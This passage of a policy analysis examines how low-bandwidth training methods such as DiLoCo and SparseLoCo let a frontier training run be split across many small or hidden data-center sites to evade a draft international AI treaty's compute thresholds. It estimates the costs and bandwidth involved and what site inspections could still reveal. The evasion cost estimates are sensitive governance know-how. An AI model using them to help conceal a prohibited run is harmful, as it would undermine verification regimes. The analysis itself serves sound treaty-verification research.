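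The results for larger models come from simulation. The table gives the bandwidth at which chips training a model of 100 billion parameters would spend 95% of their time computing. The simulation used H = 100 for the DiLoCo variants and covered only the lines between sites, not the network inside each site.

| Method | Bandwidth for 95% computing time |
|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 391 Gbit/s |
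| Original DiLoCo | 49 Gbit/s |
| With fragments | 11 Gbit/s |
| With fragments, training during transfers | 5.2 Gbit/s |
| The same with 4-bit numbers | 1.1 Gbit/s |

In the same simulation, a model with one billion parameters needs 2.0 Gbit/s, more than the model 100 times its size. The larger model has more to send, but each of its steps takes 4.9 seconds instead of 0.1, which leaves more time to send it. The bandwidth needed also depends on how many chips the developer uses. If the example run had four times as many chips and finished a step in 2.5 seconds, it would need four times the bandwidth at the same H.

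A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it does much less computation per token than a dense model of the same size. It still has to synchronize all its parameters, so it needs more bandwidth relative to its computation. Even so, in the simulation of DeepSeek-V3, about 4 Gbit/s is enough to keep the chips in nearly full use, whereas synchronous training would need about 1 Tbit/s.

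Simple rounding seems unable to go much below four bits. In Douillard, Rush and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), 4-bit updates raised the loss of a two-billion-parameter model by 0.09% compared with 16-bit ones. Two-bit updates raised it by 32% and made the model useless on most of the image tests.

### Sending only the largest changes

Another way to shrink the update is to leave out most of it. Douillard and colleagues tried sending only the largest values or a random selection in their 2025 experiments, and found that this worked considerably worse than rounding. Small changes that are never selected are lost, even if they would have pushed a weight in the same direction every round.

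SparseLoCo, presented in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), solves this problem with error feedback, which means that each site stores what it doesn't send and adds it to the next update. Each site keeps a store E with one number per parameter and, after H local steps, does the following:

1. It adds the new pseudo-gradient to the faded store: E ← βE + Δ_m, where β is a factor that makes old entries fade.
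2. It picks the largest entries of E, rounds them to a few bits and sends them.
3. It subtracts what it has sent from E and keeps the remainder for the next round.

The sites then average the updates they have received and apply the result to the shared weights. If a weight changes by 0.001 in every round, the change may be too small to send at first, but the weight's entry in the store grows until it is large enough. The store also replaces the momentum in DiLoCo's last stage. Since each round removes only a few entries, most of the store is a fading sum of past updates, much like V.

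How much this saves depends on the share of values sent and the number of bits needed to give each value's position. Choosing the largest values within each small section of the model keeps that number low, because a position within a small section takes few bits. Suppose a site sends 2% of the example's trillion values and uses 16 bits for each value and its position combined. One update is then 40 gigabytes, and with H = 100 the average traffic is 0.32 Gbit/s. An ordinary business connection could carry that, but an average household's upload speed would be too low.

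### Losing and regaining a site

The methods described so far assume that every replica takes part in every exchange. If one site stops, the others have to wait or reorganize the run. This is inconvenient for an operator who wants to clear one site for an inspection while the others keep training.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google released in April 2026, removes this dependence. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared weights and collects fragments from whichever replicas are available. It can proceed with a single replica, but waits briefly for others when there is time to spare. It gives more influence to replicas that have processed more text since their last exchange. Replicas never wait for one another, so they can run at different speeds and on different generations of chips.

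Google built the system to cope with equipment failures, and most of the tests simulated such failures. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, a run with eight replicas would spend 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for an advanced form of synchronous training that can drop failed machines and continue with the rest. A model with five billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens under these simulated failures, scored an average of 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for synchronous training without failures.

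The Decoupled DiLoCo team also did a real training run across the United States, with eight replicas of a 12-billion-parameter model: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The run was about as fast as one with all eight replicas in the same data center. Synchronous training over the same lines was more than ten times slower. The team admits that the comparison with synchronous training is somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large synchronous run would have reserved more bandwidth.

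Replicas can also come and go during training, which matters more for inspections. In another experiment, the team began with four replicas and intermittently added up to twelve more, as if borrowing chips that were free at night. The run finished in 62% of the time for the same total computation, with no clear loss of quality. If the company in the opening example used such a system at five equal sites, it could clear one for a day and continue training at four-fifths of the speed.

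Bringing a site back into the run takes more bandwidth than keeping it there. After a long absence, a replica needs a recent copy of the weights and optimizer state from another site. The team allows at most H steps for this, so that the copy isn't too old when it arrives. In the example run, with H = 100, this means moving 12 terabytes in 1,000 seconds, which requires 96 Gbit/s. Over a 10 Gbit/s line, the copy would take 2.7 hours. The operator could pause the other sites for that time or let the returning replica start further behind than the team considered safe. Neither would be a serious obstacle if inspectors came once a month, but with daily visits to different sites, the operator would face this problem repeatedly.

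A central syncer is also a single point through which all updates pass. Researchers are testing alternatives called gossip methods, in which replicas mix their weights only partially and never become exactly equal. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), replicas mix the previous round's weights while they continue training, and stop briefly to mix their latest pseudo-gradients. The paper reports quality comparable or nearly equal to DiLoCo's, and better tolerance of failed connections. However, letting the replicas differ more to keep the chips busy makes training less stable.

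### What infrequent synchronization costs

All these methods save bandwidth by letting each replica train on its own data for H steps before it synchronizes with the others. During those steps the replicas diverge, and what one learns may not fit well with what the others have learned. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), DiLoCo's central limitation is that reducing communication in this way makes the combined update worse.

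Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas are nearly perpendicular, so they partly cancel out when the sites average them. For example, the average of eight perpendicular arrows of equal length is only about a third as long as each arrow. Averaging the lengths and directions separately compensated for this and raised the mean text score of a run with 16 replicas from 52.7 to 54.5.

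Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied how the effect of infrequent synchronization on loss changes with model size and the number of replicas. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters using one, two, four and eight replicas, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. Each model size was trained on the same total amount of text regardless of the number of replicas, and the replicas synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than in synchronous training.

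| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Loss rises with the number of replicas, but the increase is smaller for larger models. With two replicas, DiLoCo did slightly better than synchronous training from 2.4 billion parameters upward. Some of this advantage comes from the momentum in the last stage rather than from splitting the training into replicas. A single replica with the same momentum had a lower loss than synchronous training at every model size, and a developer with one large site could also use this method.

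Lowering the loss even slightly takes a lot more computation. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to synchronous training, a 1% reduction in loss would require about 23% more computation, assuming the usual ratio of training text to model size. The 0.3% penalty for four replicas at 10 billion parameters is therefore equivalent to about 6% more computation, and the 1.1% penalty for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters to about a quarter more.

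The researchers also fitted one formula to all the DiLoCo results, with N as the number of parameters:

Loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

According to this formula, doubling the number of replicas raises the loss by 0.8% whatever the size of the model, so it doesn't reflect the shrinking penalty in the table. Separate curves for each number of replicas do reflect it, and they predict that DiLoCo with four replicas would beat synchronous training above roughly 4 billion parameters. But in the actual run at 10 billion, DiLoCo's loss was still 0.3% higher, the same gap as at 2.4 billion. The researchers had not tuned the settings at that size, which might explain the difference. Either way, the curves are a weak basis for predicting results at a trillion parameters.

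Google's later system, Decoupled DiLoCo, did somewhat better. With eight replicas and 9 billion parameters, it averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for synchronous training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. Longer training also seems to help. In Douillard and colleagues' 2025 experiments with a billion parameters, the loss was 2.6% higher with four replicas than with two after 25 billion tokens, but only 0.8% higher after 250 billion.

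The interval between exchanges has a similar effect. In the 2023 experiments, synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut communication to a twentieth and raised perplexity by 2.9%. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that the loss rose with the interval, but less so for larger models. An operator with a slow line can therefore choose a longer interval and make up the lost quality with more computation. Two large sites would lose little or nothing by synchronizing every 30 to 100 steps. An operator who wants to hide the run at many sites over slow lines has to accept the penalties for both the number of sites and the longer interval.

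### Splitting the model by layers instead

All of these methods require each site to hold a complete replica of the model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by dividing the model's layers among the sites. The sites exchange activations (the intermediate results) and equally large gradients in return.

The amount of data depends on how much text passes through the model, not on the number of parameters. A dense model with a trillion parameters might pass about 25,000 numbers, or 50 kilobytes, per token from one layer to the next. One step of the example run processes about 63 million tokens, so the first site sends 3.2 terabytes to the second and receives as much in return. At one step every ten seconds, this requires 2.5 Tbit/s in each direction, which is more than exchanging gradients requires.

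Sites that each hold half the model can't use DiLoCo's main saving. A replica can train alone for 100 steps because it has all the layers, but half a model can't process a single batch without the other half. The operator can shrink the activations or split the batch so that both sites always have work, but can't postpone the exchange. The two approaches can be combined by dividing each replica into pipeline stages and synchronizing the replicas rarely. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo in this way, with a separate update for each stage. This reduces the traffic between replicas, but the stages of one replica still have to exchange activations at every step, so stages in different buildings would need a fast link even though the replicas could be far apart.

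### Bandwidth for the example run

The last table applies each method to the example model at two sites. The rates are averages in each direction, assuming the data moves while the chips are computing. That assumption is realistic for the methods with fragments, but the original DiLoCo would need a much faster line to avoid long waits. The Decoupled DiLoCo row uses Google's published settings of 24 fragments and one exchange per step, except that it assumes 4-bit numbers. The SparseLoCo row uses the assumptions given above.

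If more sites take part and pass their updates around a ring, each site has to send more data. For gradients and full pseudo-gradients, each site would need 1.6 times the rate in the table with five sites, and twice the rate with a very large number of sites.

| Method | Data sent by each site | Interval | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline stages | 3.2 TB of activations or their gradients | 10 seconds | 2.5 Tbit/s |
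| Synchronous replicas | 2 TB gradient | 10 seconds | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, H = 24, 4-bit | 21 GB fragment | 10 seconds | 17 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 16-bit | 2 TB pseudo-gradient | 17 minutes | 16 Gbit/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 100, 4-bit | 14 GB fragment | 28 seconds | 4 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 500, 16-bit | 2 TB pseudo-gradient | 83 minutes | 3.2 Gbit/s |
| SparseLoCo, H = 100, 2% of values | 40 GB partial update | 17 minutes | 0.3 Gbit/s |

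## How large a model can be trained this way, and on how small a site?

In theory, low-communication training lets distant sites train a trillion-parameter model over commercially available connections. The largest well-documented run over the public internet reached 72.7 billion parameters, about a fourteenth of that. For larger runs on very small sites, the evidence comes from a simulator, and its results depend a good deal on whether one measures how much computation the sites can do or how good a model that computation would produce.

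### Runs over the public internet

The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first language model of around 10 billion parameters trained across the globe. Prime Intellect trained it on a trillion tokens, with up to 14 participants at once. Each participant had eight H100s, half the number that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow at an undeclared site. The copies of the model trained separately for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then exchanged 8-bit pseudo-gradients using DiLoCo. An exchange took 8.3 minutes on average, so the chips spent 82% of their time computing, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026).

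INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing earns 25%. Meta's slightly smaller Llama-2-7B, which was trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%. Kryś and colleagues thought it unclear how far such results count against the method, since the developers had mainly wanted to show that a global run was possible.

Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation, 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half the level at which the draft treaty's ban begins. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Going by the speed Rahman lists for the closely related GB200, eight B200s amount to about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly above the draft's limit for undeclared sites. The replicas trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, then synchronized for 70 seconds, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

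SparseLoCo made the short exchange possible by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. From every 4,096 values in the pseudo-gradient, each participant sent 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 values at 32 bits each.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B, and at least 70 participants did at some point. An automated validator scored their updates and rejected bad ones, a precaution that an operator who owns all the sites wouldn't need. The developers had to extend the training schedule because fewer participants joined than they had planned for. Late in the run, the loss stopped improving until they made the shared updates smaller.

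The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. It scored about four percentage points lower than Llama-2-70B on each of two tests of everyday reasoning. These scores show that the run produced a working model of its size, but not how much dispersing the training reduced its quality, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two developers used different data and training recipes. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

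The speed of the participants' connections is also unclear. Lidin and colleagues state limits of 110 Mbit/s for sending and 500 Mbit/s for receiving. But with the compression they describe, one update takes up about two gigabytes, and every participant downloads the updates of up to 19 others. At 500 Mbit/s, these downloads would take ten minutes, and the chips would compute for only about 60% of the time. The reported 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. Covenant-72B would then be good evidence that training works over fast business lines, but weaker evidence that it works over household ones. Each participant also has to download more as the number of participants grows, so this way of sharing updates would have to change for hundreds of sites.

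Psyche Consilience, a model from the startup Nous Research, has 40 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues tested a version trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and it scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

Pluralis-8B used the smallest sites. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026, *Agora*) trained it mostly on consumer graphics cards. They split the model, which has 8.6 billion parameters, into seven pipeline stages and trained it on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Over that time 330 machines contributed, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times.

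Avraham and colleagues shrank the activations passed between stages about a hundredfold to suit slow links. They report 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster and a final loss close to that of a conventional reference run. The same reduction would cut the pipeline traffic of the trillion-parameter example from 2.5 Tbit/s to 25 Gbit/s, which is still far more than a home connection can carry. Their run was also small, as its reported speed and efficiency imply that the whole pool had the capacity of about 40 H100s.

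In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a larger model than Covenant-72B. It says the model has 107 billion parameters and was trained in July 2025 over 1 Gbit/s connections, using technology developed with China Mobile. The release doesn't give the amount of training text, which is needed to calculate the size of the run. 0G Labs also announced that it was training the model again in public and would release the weights and test results on completion. Until outsiders can examine those, the claim is weak evidence. In May 2026, Rahman counted Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo.

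### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest training runs over the internet at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, with about 1/140 of the computation Epoch estimates for GPT-5. The gap to the newest models is probably wider.

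Training runs over the internet have grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, while frontier training has recently grown by 5 times a year. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect that this decade, because organizers would have to gather an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on donated computers. At its peak speed, it could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about enough to train GPT-4. As a more generous comparison, the Bitcoin network's hardware is worth around $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

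This obstacle applies to communities that rely on contributed chips. A government that evades a treaty may already own the chips, or have the money to buy them secretly, so the technical limits matter more. But Epoch AI expects that developers could combine existing methods to train much larger models over the internet, and that bandwidth won't be the limit any time soon.

The number of replicas is a harder problem. Epoch AI interprets experiments by Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one replica to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the computation by 1.5. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 replicas would need six times the computation to match the quality of a centralized run. An operator with enough chips and time could still do it.

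### Simulating sites below the treaty's threshold

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what an evader could train under the draft treaty. Each simulated site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the most an owner could keep undeclared. The sites communicate at 100 Mbit/s with a 0.1-second delay, and the run may last up to 740 days.

The time limit arises because chips, algorithms and budgets improve, so a run that takes too long will be overtaken by one that starts later with more resources and better methods. At recent growth rates, the longest sensible run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow progress to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for algorithms and 3% for spending, which raises the limit to two years. Scher and colleagues had treated two years as impractically long when they set their chip threshold, so they and Rahman disagree partly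 about how long an evader would be willing to wait.

The simulator covers pre-training, the main phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning after pre-training needs less communication between sites, because most of the computation goes into generating attempts at tasks. Each site can do this alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

To compare dispersed and central training, Rahman multiplies the operations that the chips perform by an efficiency factor η, between 0 and 1. The result is the amount of computation in one ordinary cluster that would do the same job:

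Local-equivalent computation = operations performed × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The four parts of η stand for four kinds of loss:

- η_H is the loss from synchronizing rarely. It equals 1 − α log10(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α gets smaller as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps wastes about 9% of the computation.
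- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, relying on the results of Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging replicas that have learned different things. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest loss in most of the simulated runs.
- η_act applies only if several sites share one replica as pipeline stages. It covers the damage from compressing activations and the time that stages spend waiting for each other.

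A second correction, χ, accounts for an imbalance between the size of the model and the amount of training text. A given amount of computation produces the best model at a particular balance of the two. Small sites can't hold large models, so a big dispersed run has to train too small a model on too much text, and each additional trillion tokens improves it less. Multiplying the local-equivalent computation by χ gives the quality-adjusted computation, which is the amount a well-balanced central run would need to produce an equally good model.

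The table shows the cheapest arrangement that Rahman found for each target. The targets are in local-equivalent computation, before the correction for proportions. They include the thresholds for the draft treaty's ban (10^24), the European Union's strictest duties for general-purpose models (10^25) and California's SB 53 (10^26). The amounts of training text are calculated from Rahman's figures, using the usual six operations per parameter per token.

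| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Parameters | η | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Text, trillion tokens | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2, with 16 H100s each | 91 billion | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3 | $1.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7, with 16 GH200s each | 160 billion | 0.60 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 | 34, with 16 GH200s each | 160 billion | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 28 | $31 million |
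| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101, with 16 GH200s each | 160 billion | 0.26 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 85 | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625, with 50 A100s each | 250 billion | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 170 | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880, with 16 H100s each | 180 billion | 0.42 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 140 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 | 4,706, with 16 H100s each | 180 billion | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 240 | $3.8 billion |

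A single site would come close to 10^24 FLOP in two years on its own, so the first row is less surprising than it looks. The cases with dozens of sites are more telling, because there the operator exceeds the ban's limit by a factor of ten for two or three times the price of a large house in an expensive city.

Memory limits the size of the model, and a 91-billion-parameter model fills the memory of sixteen H100s. The middle rows use GH200s and A100s because they have more memory relative to their speed than H100s do. None of these sites could hold a replica of the trillion-parameter model in the example.

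In the last two rows, each pair of sites splits a replica into pipeline stages, and the cost rises steeply. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies the price by more than 120. By Rahman's figures, each site's 16 H100s perform only a fifteenth as many operations in the largest run as in the two-site run. The chips presumably sit idle the rest of the time, until activations arrive over the 100 Mbit/s line.

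Rahman also varied the bandwidth for the 10^25 target:

| Bandwidth | Sites | Steps between exchanges | η | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | 4 | 0.42 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | 61 | 0.15 | $119 million |
| Chinese average (47 Mbit/s upload) | 38 | 25 | 0.33 | $34 million |
| US average (57 Mbit/s upload) | 34 | 20 | 0.36 | $31 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | 19 | 0.37 | $31 million |
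| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | 7 | 0.54 | $19 million |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | 2 | 0.82 | $13 million |

At 100 Mbit/s, dispersed hardware costs about three times as much as a single cluster. Faster lines remove most of that extra cost, and average household connections add little to it. Costs climb sharply only at 30 Mbit/s and below, and at 10 Mbit/s the cheapest arrangement again uses pipeline pairs. The delay of a tenth of a second makes no noticeable difference because each exchange takes far longer.

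### What the dispersed runs would be worth

Rahman concludes that dispersed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, and that the models could be as capable as current frontier models. The results support the first claim much better than the second. After both corrections, the largest run is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of well-proportioned central training. That equals the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and is about a third of the estimate for GPT-5. An evader could still train a better model than GPT-4 with that much compute by using newer algorithms and data.

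Adding sites helps little once the model is too large for the memory at each site. The 101-site run costs three times as much as the 34-site run and provides about a fifth more quality-adjusted computation. At the speeds Rahman assumes, a single cluster of about 410 H100s could perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years and would cost around $21 million. Training a model of the same quality across 4,706 sites would cost about 180 times as much.

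Rahman replies that the correction for the ratio of text to model size is too harsh. Developers often train a small model on more text than is ideal for its size, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. They can then use the compute they save to let the model run longer on each answer. This is a fair point about the smaller runs, which use up to seven times the ideal amount of text, but it is less convincing for the largest, which uses 51 times as much as is ideal.

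An evader may not have enough text to train models this large. Rahman assumes an unlimited supply of good data and concedes that this favors the evader, since the upper cases would need tens of trillions of tokens, more than developers have collected from the open web. The table suggests that the shortage begins with smaller runs and becomes more severe than that. The 10^25 run already needs 28 trillion tokens, about twice what DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, and the 10^26 run needs 16 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. An evader could repeat the same text, but a model learns less from each repetition. Rahman expects this to reduce quality moderately, which seems optimistic for the last four rows.

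### Shorter runs and untested scales

Rahman grants that the chance of discovery grows with every month of a two-year run, but argues that even in six months the simulated arrangements would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins. If the relevant threshold is the treaty's 10^24 FLOP, this is true only of the larger arrangements. In six months the 34-site run would reach about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the two-site run would reach only 3 × 10^23, which is below the threshold.

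A shorter run therefore needs more sites. Interpolating between Rahman's efficiency figures suggests that an operator would need about nine sites with 16 GH200s each to pass 10^24 FLOP in six months, at a cost of about $8 million. Passing 10^25 FLOP in that time would take roughly 260 sites and $240 million. The treaty's ban therefore remains cheap to break in a short run, but passing the higher thresholds becomes considerably more expensive.

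The simulator also assumes that all sites finish their work at the same time. Real machines fail or fall behind, but this assumption is the least worrying of the simplifications, because Google's Decoupled DiLoCo and the Pluralis run both kept training while participants dropped out.

Scale is a more serious uncertainty. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Applying them to the simulated runs means extrapolating to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. Much shorter extrapolations have failed, including Charles and colleagues' curves for four replicas at 10 billion parameters.

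Rahman answers that the assumptions beyond the tested range are mostly pessimistic, and cites Covenant-72B as a check. The simulator originally modeled 16-fold compression, and Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold with little apparent loss. Covenant-72B also matched Llama-2-70B after training on less text, which Rahman takes as confirmation of the simulator's predictions. But better data could explain that match equally well, and nobody trained the same model synchronously for comparison. Epoch AI's reading of the same experiments is more persuasive evidence that Rahman's estimates are cautious. It implies that about half the computation would be effective with 34 replicas, while Rahman's η for that case is 0.37.

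The pipeline runs are the most sensitive to these choices. With eight stages and cautious assumptions about compressed activations, η_act alone falls to 0.56, and the quality-adjusted computation at 2,000 sites is 49% lower than in Rahman's best estimate. The correction for proportions could be wrong in either direction, because it rests on models trained with at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman considers the finding that runs can cross existing thresholds robust, but the exact values above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The finding does seem robust for 10^24 and probably for 10^25, where the simulated runs involve a few dozen sites and models only about twice the size of Covenant-72B. But the 10^26 case depends on thousands of pipeline pairs, and no published run resembles it.

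### Fewer and larger sites

Most of these difficulties come from the limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site. Rahman notes that costs rise much less steeply if the sites can be larger. For example, an operator could hide ten sites with 1,000 H100s each for about $500 million. Each site would have 80 terabytes of chip memory, enough for a replica of the trillion-parameter example, so the operator would not need pipelines between sites or a model that is too small. With an efficiency of about 0.54, interpolated from Rahman's results for 7 and 34 sites, the ten sites would do the equivalent of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, close to the roughly 3 × 10^26 that the example run takes. With Streaming DiLoCo and 4-bit updates, each site would need a connection of less than 2 Gbit/s.

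This operator would spend about an eighth as much as the one with 4,706 tiny sites and get a far better model. But every site would be about 60 times over the draft treaty's limit, so any site that inspectors found would be a violation, whatever its chips were doing. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether states could find data centers of this size. For an evader who wants a model near the frontier, hidden sites of about 1,000 chips are therefore a more plausible choice than thousands of sites within the limit.

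Splitting a run across two or three very large sites hardly limits the size of the model. Training with so few replicas loses little quality, and companies with their own fiber can synchronize the sites at every step anyway. The operator can train any model its chips and electricity allow, but only in buildings that inspectors already know about or could easily find.

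## What can a visit to one site still reveal?

Inspectors who enter a data center can learn what its equipment can do, what is running that day and, if the records are good, what ran there before. If the whole training run has been moved before they arrive, they have to rely on those records. If the run is split across several sites, part of it is still there to inspect, but that part may look like a smaller run that the agreement allows.

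Most proposals for international AI agreements still include site visits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections at short notice.

### What inspectors could check

| Evidence | After the run has moved away | At one site of a dispersed run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Matches the inventory | Matches the inventory |
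| Cabling between chips | Still shows whether the site could train a large model | Shows whether the site could train a replica |
| External links | Show how fast a checkpoint could have left | Show which ways of synchronizing are possible |
| Power records | Training until the move, then a change | Training throughout |
| Job records | A job that ended soon after the notice | A job that may pass for a separate, smaller run |
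| Stored models | Possibly nothing | The whole model or part of it |

The chip count is the simplest check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that operators register their AI chips and that inspectors check a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, checking 300 serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip 95% of the time. Random checks also limit what inspectors see, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends them to protect trade secrets. But an operator can relocate or disperse a run without moving any chips, so finding every chip in place is not evidence against either.

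Inspectors can tell from the cabling what the chips could do together. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting it, for example by giving each group of 128 chips fast internal links but only a narrow connection to everything else. This connection could carry text to and from customers but not training updates. A group of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, and the trillion-parameter example needs 16, so no group could train a replica alone in the usual way. Inspectors would then only have to check that the limits were still in place, though they would also need seals or cameras because an operator could rewire the groups between visits.

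External links are weaker evidence. A 10 Gbit/s line is fast enough to synchronize the example run with Streaming DiLoCo, but many businesses have one. A slow line is more informative, because 100 Mbit/s would be too slow for any of the methods compared earlier at the settings given there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's traffic for later checks, which would give inspectors evidence from before their visit.

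Power readings also remain after the run ends, if the operator can't alter them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a detector that searches these readings for the rhythm of training steps. That rhythm should also appear at each site of a dispersed run, because the chips inside one building still work in sync. Scher and Thiergart were skeptical that power use could identify training at a site run by a determined state, unless inspectors got temporary access to the code and could record the power use of known jobs. The newer results are more encouraging, but the rhythm shows only that chips were training, which doesn't help at a site with a declared, lawful training run.

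Job records could fill this gap through what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator records what every chip did, inspectors verify parts of the record, and the operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The draft treaty's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 278,000 H100-hours, which the example's 38,000 chips can complete in 7.3 hours. To rule out such a run at this site, the accounts for a three-month period would have to be accurate to about a third of a percent. A run the size of the example would be much harder to conceal because it would take up the whole three months.

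Spreading a training run across sites leaves a smaller gap in each site's compute records. A site with 1,000 H100s would need 13% of its three-month capacity to reach 10^24 FLOP alone. If ten such sites shared the run with no loss of efficiency, each would need only 1.3%. With a 5% margin of error in the records, inspectors would detect the gap at the single site but not at any of the ten. They could add up the gaps from all ten, but an honest operator's record-keeping errors would add up too.

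### Whole models, partial models and empty disks

The evidence inspectors can find in storage depends on how the operator divided the run. In a data-parallel run, each site has a full copy of the model and its optimizer state. Inspectors with access to that copy can count the parameters, test what the model can do and see how far through the training data it had got. Training a trillion-parameter model on 170 billion tokens takes more than 10^24 FLOP, so one complete checkpoint could prove the violation even if inspectors didn't know about the other sites.

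A model's weights alone would be weaker evidence of training, because a company that serves a finished model to customers keeps identical copies at many sites, and the agreement may allow this. Optimizer state is stronger evidence because inference doesn't use it. Weights that change from one day to the next are also stronger evidence.

In a pipeline-parallel run, each site has only some of the model's layers, so inspectors visiting one site can't run the model or measure its abilities, and may not know how many layers are elsewhere. They may still be able to trace how the layers at that site were trained. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, argues that a fragment of a model is useless to an inspector but is the nearly unique product of one training history. The operator could therefore be required to present training records that would produce exactly the weights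 in that fragment. Shavit considers it plausible, though not proven, that inspectors could recognize false records.

A site that the run has left may contain no part of the model, unless forensic examiners can recover deleted data. Once inspectors reach a site, dispersal into full replicas is therefore the easiest arrangement to prove, and relocation is the hardest.

### The chance of visiting the right site

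A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how the number of sites and the strength of the evidence combine. A country has 20 declared sites, and inspectors visit two at random. If a prohibited run is at one of them, the inspectors have a 10% chance (2/20) of visiting that site.

Now suppose the operator spreads the run over five sites. There are C(20,2) = 190 possible pairs of sites, and C(15,2) = 105 of them include none of the five. The chance that inspectors visit at least one involved site is

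1 − C(15,2)/C(20,2) = 1 − 105/190 ≈ 45%.

Spreading the run across sites has made inspectors more than four times as likely to visit a site involved in it. But if such a visit proves the violation only one time in five, the chance of proof falls to about 10%, the same as when the run stays at a single site and a visit there always proves the violation. The table shows the calculation for other cases.

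| Sites in the run | Proof at every visit | Proof at one visit in two | Proof at one visit in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| 10 | 76% | 44% | 19% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% | 36% |

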